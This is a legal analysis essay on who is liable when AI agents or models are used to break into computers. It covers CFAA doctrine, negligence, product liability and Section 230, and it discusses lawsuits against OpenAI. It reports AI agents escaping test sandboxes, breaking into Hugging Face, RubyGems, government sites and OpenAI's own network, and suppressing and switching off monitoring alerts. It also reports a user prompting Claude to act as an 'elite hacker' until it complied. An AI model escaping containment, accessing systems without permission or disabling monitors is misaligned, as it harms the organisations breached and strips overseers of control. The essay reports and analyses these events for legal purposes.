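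Kerr's approach might explain the result in *Power Ventures*, since Power was promoting itself. But the court relied on Facebook's letter, and defended this with its own analogy. If a woman lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box and he goes to the bank carrying a shotgun, the bank can throw him out and forbid him to return, even though he still has her key.

The analogy works because the bank has its own property and its other customers to protect. Amazon made a similar argument about security, but its evidence was weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Amazon also compared agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Respecting that decision may be good business practice, but an app that ignored it would not usually be committing a crime.

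Kerr's test seems better for a shop. If the owner's refusal were always decisive, any company could make using a competitor's product a federal offence by sending a letter that refuses access. The owner's refusal deserves more weight where a mistake could hurt other people, as in a hospital's records system or a bank's payment network. Neither approach helps an ordinary hacker, who has no right to access the computer and so has no permission to pass on to an agent.

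### Consequences for hacking cases

Suppose a man who has lost his job tells an agent to get into his former employer's payroll system. If the agent works as Comet does, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning implies that he, not the developer, accesses the system, even if the developer's servers worked out every step of the attack. The employer could sue him, but he may have little money. To prosecute under the CFAA, a prosecutor would probably have to treat the developer as an accomplice, or charge it with intentionally damaging a computer by transmitting code, an offence that doesn't require access.

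A court might not extend the ruling that far. Smith was worried about making criminals of ordinary shoppers, and that concern does not apply when the customer has told the agent to break into a computer. Many agents, unlike Comet, run on the developer's machines and connect to other websites from there. Their developers could not use Perplexity's best argument, and would look more like Power, whose own internet address Facebook had tried to block. It would be strange if liability for the same attack depended on whether the browser was on a customer's laptop or in a data centre, and that distinction would give developers a reason to move the browser to the laptop.

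A customer's innocent request could leave nobody liable under the CFAA. For example, a woman might ask an agent for the cheapest flight to Denver, and the agent might find an airline employee's password and log in to look at unpublished fares. She didn't intend a break-in. If a court followed the Perplexity ruling, it would find that the developer didn't access the airline's computers. The agent is only a tool, so it can't be liable either. The airline could still sue the developer for negligence, but, like Hugging Face, it would have difficulty recovering purely financial losses.

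When an AI agent breaks into a computer during a test, there is no customer to whom a court could attribute the access. If the agent is a tool, the obvious candidate for its user is the company that gave it the task and ran it on its own servers. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that somebody else accessed Hugging Face's computers, although a prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI did so intentionally. The journalist Joe Patrice found that intent in the agents themselves, but the ruling makes this harder to do because the Ninth Circuit looked for a person using the tool.

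## Criminals who use a company's AI model to break in

Criminals who use a commercial model to break into computers are often unidentified, abroad or without money, so victims and prosecutors have a reason to consider legal action against the company that supplied the model.

Under current law, a developer is unlikely to be convicted unless it set out to help criminals. A negligence claim is more likely to succeed because the victim doesn't have to prove that the developer intended any harm. But the victim would have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed to a crime that someone else chose to commit, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

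### The documented campaigns

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal copied their data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude Code collected passwords, helped to penetrate the networks, analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

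In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could check.

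The best-documented case of 2026 is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, because investigators recovered a forensic record of it. Check Point Research attributes the breach to a single operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group that used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) reports that the stolen data included 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data. Live Science reports that 195 million identities were stolen. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the count presumably includes duplicates and old records.

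Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli security company, found that the user had written prompts in Spanish telling Claude to act as an elite hacker. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims. If Gambit noticed the attack first, a victim could ask why Anthropic's monitoring missed thousands of commands.

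No victim of these campaigns appears to have sued Anthropic or OpenAI. Many may not know that the intruder used a model, or which one, and Anthropic's reports don't name most victims. Mexico's government does know, and it has sued American companies over crime in Mexico before, though without success.

### Whether the developer owes the victim a duty

A negligence claim starts with a duty of care, a legal obligation to be careful towards the person who was harmed. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals, but they may have one if their own conduct created or increased the danger.

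Two California cases show how a court might approach this. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had encouraged the race. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple had designed a way to lock the app in moving vehicles but had not included it. An appeals court held that Apple owed them no duty.

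A developer would rely on *Modisette*. Its model, like a phone, has millions of lawful users, and the developer did not encourage misuse. But FaceTime only distracted the driver, whereas Claude carried out parts of the attacks. Anthropic could also monitor its model's activity and close the account, while Apple had no practical way to take a phone out of a driver's hand. The victim's argument is therefore stronger when the model acts as an agent and runs commands than when it only answers questions.

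The victim must also show that the harm was foreseeable. This is the easiest step, since developers publish reports about criminals misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, refers to earlier reports from March, August and November 2025. A developer that has published several such reports could hardly argue that it did not expect further misuse.

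### The criminal as an intervening cause

The developer could also argue that the criminal's decision to attack was a superseding cause, meaning an event that breaks the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Courts usually accept this argument only if the crime was unforeseeable, so it fails when the crime is one the developer should have guarded against.

In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers working at a school stole chemicals from an unsecured storeroom and left them in bushes, where an eight-year-old found them and was badly burned. New York's highest court held that the theft did not excuse the school authorities, because the risk of theft was the reason to lock up the chemicals. Filters against hacking likewise exist because some users will try to hack.

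AB 316 wouldn't prevent the developer from blaming the human criminal, but that might not save it much money. Suppose a hacked company in California loses $2 million, and a jury puts 95 per cent of the fault on the hacker and 5 per cent on the developer. California's rule on shared financial losses could let the company collect the whole $2 million from the developer, which would then have to recover $1.9 million from a hacker nobody can find. Judges who think this unfair may hold that the developer owed the company no duty.

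### Proof that the carelessness made the difference

Besides proving that the hacker used the model, the victim must show that the break-in probably would not have happened, or would have done less harm, if the developer had taken reasonable care, for example by closing the account after the first warning.

Anthropic tries to measure something similar, which it calls uplift, meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of the attack. In the 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that someone selling ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files, "appears to have been dependent on AI to develop functional malware". An organisation hit by that ransomware could help its case considerably by quoting this against Anthropic.

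Uplift figures for a whole campaign are harder to use in an individual case. Suppose a hacker using a model breaks into 20 companies in a month, and a similar hacker without one would have managed 5. The model then accounts for 15 of the 20 break-ins, so each victim can argue that there is a 75 per cent chance it would otherwise have been safe, which meets the civil standard of more likely than not. If the hacker would have managed 12 without the model, the chance falls to 40 per cent and every victim loses, even though the model caused eight of the break-ins. Courts are also wary of purely statistical proof. A victim would do better with a transcript showing that the model found the flaw the hacker used to get in.

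Stolen accounts complicate this further. Software connects to a model with an API key, a password-like code that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic found that affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters had used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political groups, and the traffic blended in with that of the real customers. In such cases the developer could blame the customer who exposed the key and argue that it could not easily have told the hacker apart from a legitimate user.

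Even a victim that proves all this might recover little in negligence, because the economic loss rule applies here too.

### Product liability

Someone suing over a defective product must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In California, even a bystander who never bought the product can sue. A hacking victim's first difficulty would be showing that a model is a product, because courts traditionally applied these rules to physical goods.

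In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, which courts had treated as a product because pilots use it as a tool, much like a compass. A model's answer about how firewalls work resembles the mushroom guide, while an agent that scans a network and runs commands on it looks much more like a tool.

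The closest ruling on AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision. The state of Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges product liability violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

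If a model is a product, a court must then decide whether its design was defective. One California test compares the design's risks with its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Once the victim shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states, the victim must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

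Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models might provide the alternative. Anthropic found that the hackers in its 2026 report had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. A victim could argue that Anthropic should have put the same safeguards on every model.

Anthropic could reasonably answer that more capable models justify stricter safeguards, but that strict safeguards also block legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated a break-in to its own systems. Some precautions would interfere less with defenders' work, such as requiring customers to prove their identity before they use a model for security testing. But these precautions concern how the company runs its service more than how it designed the model, so they fit a negligence claim better.

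### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It bars treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

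This wording is a problem for AI developers because a model itself writes the program when a user asks for one that exploits a security flaw, whereas a stolen password posted on a forum comes from the user. During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that generating content goes beyond what the statute protects. The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have also said it does not cover generative AI.

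A developer might reply that its model only rearranges material from users and its training data. That argument could work if the user pasted in a finished attack program and asked the model to translate the comments. It is much less convincing when the model chose which weak point to attack and wrote the code, and running a command on someone's server isn't publishing.

Section 230 would not protect a developer from federal prosecution, because it expressly does not affect federal criminal law. But it overrides inconsistent state law, so a developer could raise it as a defense in a state prosecution.

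### When supplying a tool becomes a crime

Under federal law, a person who aids and abets a crime, which means knowingly and intentionally helping it happen, is as guilty as the person who commits it. For example, a locksmith who teaches a class is not guilty just because a student later commits a burglary, but he would be guilty if he opened the door for the student, knowing that the student planned to burgle the house.

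Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, was convicted of aiding and abetting computer intrusions through software he sold. His program, NanoCore, let a user control another computer remotely. IT departments use such programs for repairs, but NanoCore could also steal passwords and secretly switch on webcams. He sold it for about $25 on a forum popular with hackers, and buyers used it in attacks on more than 100,000 computers. Prosecutors did not accuse him of breaking into any of them himself. He first said that NanoCore was a legitimate tool and that he had cut off customers who abused it. In 2017, however, he pleaded guilty and admitted that he had intended malicious use. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison in 2018.

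Because Huddleston pleaded guilty, no appeals court ruled on how much proof of intent the government needed. His case is still a fair guide to who is at risk. The criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200 did much the same thing as Huddleston, but Anthropic did not, because it sells a general-purpose model and banned the criminal's account.

Just Security draws a similar line between two other companies, Backpage and FedEx. Backpage, a classified advertising site, hosted advertisements for prostitution. Its staff edited them to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress, but it gave the pharmacies the same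 service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx four days into the trial in 2016, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove intent.

Just Security thinks the companies differed partly in how detailed their help was. On that measure an AI developer looks worse than either of them, because its model may write the attack code, run it and calculate the ransom. If a human employee did all this for a customer, the company would not be comparable to FedEx. The developer's defence is that no employee did, and that the company offered the criminal only what it offered other customers.

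The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to treat knowledge of misuse as enough in civil cases:

- ***Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).** Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which had known that the group was using their services. The Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack. They had no special relationship with the terrorists, and had mostly just failed to stop them.
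- ***Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).** Mexico accused American gunmakers of helping dealers who sold to traffickers. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had alleged indifference to the illegal sales, not participation in them.
- ***Cox v. Sony* (2026).** Record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about customers who were sharing pirated music, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. Cox had disconnected only 32 customers for piracy. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider must intend the infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that it encouraged infringement or designed its service for it.

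*Cox* is a copyright case, and *Smith & Wesson* concerned an exception to a law that shields gunmakers, so neither directly governs hacking. But a court is unlikely to require less intent to convict someone of a crime than to award damages. The rulings also make it less legally risky for developers to monitor their users. If knowledge alone made a company an accomplice, developers would have a reason not to look for misuse.

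Prosecutors and victims can still argue for liability in some cases after *Taamneh*. The Court said that selling especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group might count as aiding it, and cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which upheld a drug wholesaler's conspiracy conviction. The wholesaler kept mailing morphine to a small-town doctor in quantities far beyond what his patients could need. The Court had earlier refused to treat people who knowingly supplied sugar to bootleggers as conspirators. Most AI models are more like sugar, but a version without hacking filters, supplied only to approved security firms, is more like morphine. A developer that kept supplying that version to a customer with no plausible legitimate use would run a real risk of liability.

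Another problem for a victim who wants to sue an accomplice under the CFAA is that the statute's right to sue doesn't mention accomplices. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court warned lower courts not to read accomplice liability into a federal statute that leaves it out. California's CDAFA is more useful to the victim, because it makes it an offence to knowingly help provide "a means of accessing" a computer in violation of the statute. The word "knowingly" probably requires more than awareness that some unidentified customer will misuse a model. But the provision could well cover a developer that knew a particular customer was breaking into computers and kept the account open.

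### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

The closest test of these ideas concerns a shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and wounded six on April 17, 2025. Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, is awaiting trial on charges of murder and attempted murder. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot gave specific advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

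Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

The problem with this argument is that ChatGPT is not a person. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, an accomplice must have had a conscious intent that the crime be committed. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent, and nothing public suggests that anyone there read the conversations before the shooting. The subpoena covers OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten others and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. Those documents could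 show that the company handled threats carelessly, which would help a civil case much more than a murder charge.

OpenAI responded that its chatbot was "not responsible" for the shooting (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting*, 2026). In June it said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in this and another shooting to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

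Florida has since moved faster in the civil courts. On June 1 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) uses the language of criminal law, alleging that OpenAI's careless release of ChatGPT led to mass shooters being "aided and abetted", but its claims are civil and include unfair trade practices and public nuisance. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026), and Florida asked for a temporary injunction on September 28 (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026). Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, has sued OpenAI separately (Cross, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, 2026).

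The criminal investigation had led to no reported charges by early December 2026. In September, Uthmeier proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). This may mean he doubts that existing law is enough.

A hacking case would be stronger than Florida's in one respect, because Claude ran commands on the Mexican agencies' computers, whereas ChatGPT allegedly gave advice that a person then acted on. The hacking case would be no stronger on intent.

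### Ignored warnings and substitute tools

A developer would face the greatest legal risk if it ignored a warning. Suppose a hospital's security team emails a developer the details of an account that is attacking the hospital's network. The developer's staff confirm the attack but leave the account open for nine days because the customer spends $40,000 a month. On the tenth day, the hacker steals patient records. The hospital would have a strong negligence claim because the developer knew who was in danger and could have prevented the theft by closing one account.

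Even then, *Cox* and the FedEx case suggest the developer would probably not be guilty as an accomplice. That could change if a salesperson had helped the customer get around the filters, or had moved the work to a second account to stop the alarms. Backpage's staff did something similar for their advertisers.

Weak filters are less serious evidence against a company than an ignored warning, because no filter stops everyone. But in the Mexican case, the model's output had already included a warning to the user about malicious intent. A victim could argue that a system able to detect the danger should have stopped helping, or at least alerted a human.

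Developers often reply that the same abilities help defenders find and repair flaws before criminals can use them. This is a good reason not to require filters that block all security work, but it doesn't excuse leaving a known criminal's account open, since closing that account wouldn't hinder defenders.

They can also argue that the criminal would have used something else. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't monitor it or switch it off. Anthropic note that frameworks for running teams of hacking agents are publicly available too. The hackers in Mexico used two companies' models, so losing one account might not have stopped them.

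But the same report also describes criminals going to considerable trouble to steal access to commercial models. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. Criminals would have had little reason to go to this trouble if a free model had been just as good. A victim could also argue that the attack would have taken longer with a weaker model, giving its security team more time to notice.

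If the available substitute was another company's equally careless service, the argument would let each developer escape liability by pointing to the other. Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Many hold anyone who negligently started one of the fires responsible. But both of those fires were burning, whereas the criminal never used the substitute model. A court may therefore allow the defence, but it should at least require evidence that this particular criminal had a working alternative.

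## The two California lawsuits against OpenAI

The first two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack came from parties that were not involved in it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. Both filed in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

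Bonta's case for the state is stronger than LASST's. LASST must show that the attack cost it money and, for its main claim, that OpenAI acted knowingly, and it could fail on either point. The state can win without proving either. Its strongest claim is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. Its claim that the testing is a public nuisance is less likely to succeed.

### What the nonprofit alleges

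LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the CDAFA, California's hacking law, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing them to be accessed, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The statute uses that term for viruses, worms and similar programs that change or transmit data without the owner's permission. The program the agents left on Hugging Face's servers to fetch new instructions could well qualify.

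LASST will have the most trouble with the word "knowingly", and Lotz reported two ways it can deal with this. One is to argue that the agents themselves knew they had no permission and that OpenAI is responsible for what they did. METR's records support the first half of this argument, since many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. But the court would have to treat a program's knowledge as the company's, just after the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's agent a tool. A California judge doesn't have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute, though the ruling is likely to carry some weight.

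LASST's other argument is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access, either with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The legal theory is more conventional, but the evidence for it is weaker. LASST says OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI has admitted that some staff knew agents had escaped the sandbox, but they could have known that without knowing the agents were inside another company. LASST also points out that OpenAI switched off the agents' hacking filters and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended, but those decisions are better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge.

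The nonprofit's "unfair" claim avoids this problem, because a business practice can be unfair under the UCL even if no other law forbids it. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people pay for its unsafe decisions. It cites an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to treat cyber defence as an urgent priority. OpenAI was thus asking the public to spend money on protection against a danger that its own tests were increasing.

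California courts disagree about how to judge unfairness when the plaintiff and defendant are not competitors. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its benefits, while others require the plaintiff to show that the practice offends a policy in an existing law. If the court weighs harms and benefits, OpenAI will stress how much a developer learns from testing a model without filters. LASST's best reply is that OpenAI could have learned most of this on machines with no route to the internet.

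OpenAI accepts that the attack was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

### What AB 316 changes

Both plaintiffs will want to use AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

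The law still allows other defences, so a defendant can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault. OpenAI can't argue that it isn't responsible because its agents chose to attack Hugging Face, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to find an unknown flaw in JFrog's software and use it to get out. Both arguments depend on the agents having done something unexpected, and judges will sometimes find it hard to separate them.

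AB 316 also does not relieve LASST of proving any part of its case. The law removes one defense, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI may still argue that nobody there knew.

LASST faces a further difficulty because the wording requires the AI to have harmed "the plaintiff". OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST would have to reply that its harm was the staff time it spent responding. Hugging Face would avoid this argument if it sued.

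### Whether the nonprofit has the right to sue

LASST does not own or lease any of the computers or data involved, so it can't sue under the CDAFA directly. It is suing under the UCL, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" business practice. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed a private group to sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute gave the group no right to sue.

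California's voters made that kind of suit harder in 2004 by passing Proposition 64, a response to lawyers who had used the UCL to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

Its best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, an insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors on how to respond. The California Supreme Court held that this staff time could count as lost money or property, because the policy threatened the association's existing mission and the association had diverted staff from other work. The court excluded time spent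 on the lawsuit or preparing for it.

This exclusion is awkward for LASST because it is a group of lawyers. If its staff spent 40 hours briefing lawmakers about the attack and 80 hours researching claims against OpenAI, only the 40 hours would count, though they would be enough because the law sets no minimum. But OpenAI could argue that LASST loses nothing by responding to unsafe technology, since it was founded to do that. LASST would then have to identify other work it put aside.

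It would probably do worse in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group could not gain the right to sue over an abortion drug by spending money to oppose it. State courts don't have to follow that rule.

LASST has a reasonable chance of surviving the first challenge to its standing, because at that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Later it will need evidence such as timesheets. If that evidence doesn't persuade the court, the case will end without a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the hacking law.

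### The order LASST wants

LASST is asking for an injunction. It is not seeking damages, which the UCL would not allow. A private plaintiff can recover only money or property that the defendant took from it, and OpenAI took none from LASST. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

The requested order might not achieve much. It would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization or causing such access, and from engaging in unlawful or unfair practices, all of which the law already forbids. If agents escaped again without anyone at OpenAI knowing, OpenAI could say it had obeyed the order.

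A more useful order would name precautions. The court could require OpenAI to have someone on duty during every test with the power to stop it, or to stop any test in which an agent escapes its sandbox. The second rule would have ended the June run that OpenAI's on-call staff let continue. Judges are often reluctant to supervise technical work in this much detail, partly because the technology may change before the case is over.

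LASST must also show that OpenAI is likely to do the same thing again. As evidence, it cites other incidents that came to light after July.

### The attorney general's allegations

California Attorney General Bonta announced his investigation in September (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. It also lists 100 unnamed "Does", a common practice in California that makes it easier to add defendants later. California did not name any executive, whereas the Florida Department of Legal Affairs seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable in its suit over ChatGPT.

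Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. He dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is good tactics because calling the AI rogue suggests that the AI itself is the wrongdoer, and Bonta wants the court to focus on the people who ran the test.

His most striking allegation is that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That doesn't necessarily mean 80 break-ins. An agent that reached the internet and read a news site might count as a loss of control without harming anyone. The incidents that the state has described, as Stanciuc lists them, are more serious:

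- **RubyGems**, a public repository of code for programmers who use the Ruby language. Constantin dates the attack to May.
- **The Wikimedia Foundation**, which runs Wikipedia.
- **DseWiki**, a German wiki.
- **Australian government websites**, from which agents took data. Bonta says the agents reached foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.
- **OpenAI's own network**, where agents gained administrator access to important systems, including the one that holds the company's login credentials.

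Stanciuc adds that OpenAI has told dozens more organisations that its agents got into their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

RubyGems may be the most important name on the list. The attack on this outside organisation happened about two months before OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7. If the people who approved the restart knew about it, they could hardly say they expected escaped agents to attack only OpenAI's own systems. That would strengthen the state's case and help a federal prosecutor. But the attack became public only after July, and there is no public evidence that those people knew of it earlier.

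Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. This careful wording means the state doesn't yet have to say whether OpenAI saw the signs and disregarded them or overlooked them, perhaps only through carelessness.

The state's account differs from OpenAI's published timeline on one detail. Bonta writes that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In the timeline, OpenAI's own investigators made the discovery and told Hugging Face. Both could be true if Bonta means Hugging Face's public announcement of July 16, which did not identify the attacker. In either version, the agents had been shut out of Hugging Face for about a week before OpenAI identified them as its own.

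Bonta can consistently say that the models behave unpredictably and that the attack was foreseeable, though OpenAI may also argue that these claims contradict each other. Harm is usually foreseeable in law if the defendant should have expected that kind of harm, even if he couldn't predict the details. For example, a farmer who lets a half-trained dog loose among sheep can't predict which one it will bite, but he should expect that it might bite one. The repeated escapes in May and June make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it had no reason to expect another.

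### Statements about safety

Bonta says OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

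He also uses OpenAI's later disclosures against it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

"Fraudulent" has an unusually broad meaning in the UCL. The state needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the statement and lost money. This makes the claim much easier to prove than one that depends on what OpenAI's staff knew about Hugging Face.

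The state must point to a specific statement. If a company says it takes safety seriously, a court will probably consider that too vague to be false. If it says it monitors every test continuously, the state can compare the claim with the records. METR agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, so the state will need OpenAI's own logs and messages to make the comparison.

OpenAI might argue that the First Amendment protects its safety reports as part of a public debate. Nike tried a similar defence after it publicly rejected criticism of conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that such statements could be commercial speech, which gets less protection, because Nike was describing its own operations to people who might buy its products. OpenAI's statements about its test environments look much the same, especially if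 it used those statements to reassure business customers.

### The subpoena

Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire, and sued 47 days later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI sent back little except public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described some incidents only in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

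OpenAI's limited response makes it harder for the company to ask for trust, since nobody outside it can check what happened in most of the about 80 incidents. But the response doesn't prove that the tests were unsafe. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons to withhold material, such as flaws it had not yet fixed or the privacy of the organisations its agents entered.

Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena instead of suing. The lawsuit lets him demand documents and question employees under oath, although OpenAI can still object to particular requests. These powers may be the most valuable part of the case for the state in its first year.

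### Why the state did not lead with the hacking law

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the CDAFA, but they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI acted knowingly. Even then, the maximum fine for each of the most serious offences is $10,000. The state can't bring a civil suit under the CDAFA for the same reason LASST can't.

The UCL and public nuisance fit the state's position better. Bonta has to prove his case only on the balance of probabilities, and he doesn't need help from Hugging Face, which has said it does not want to sue. Proposition 64's requirement that plaintiffs show a loss does not apply to the attorney general. He has four years to bring a UCL claim, and a judge would decide it, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury under the UCL, even when the government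 asks for penalties.

Both laws also address future conduct. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the state wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices as well as money. A fine for the July attack would not by itself change how OpenAI runs its next test. The safety commitments in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreement with the state were another possible basis for action.

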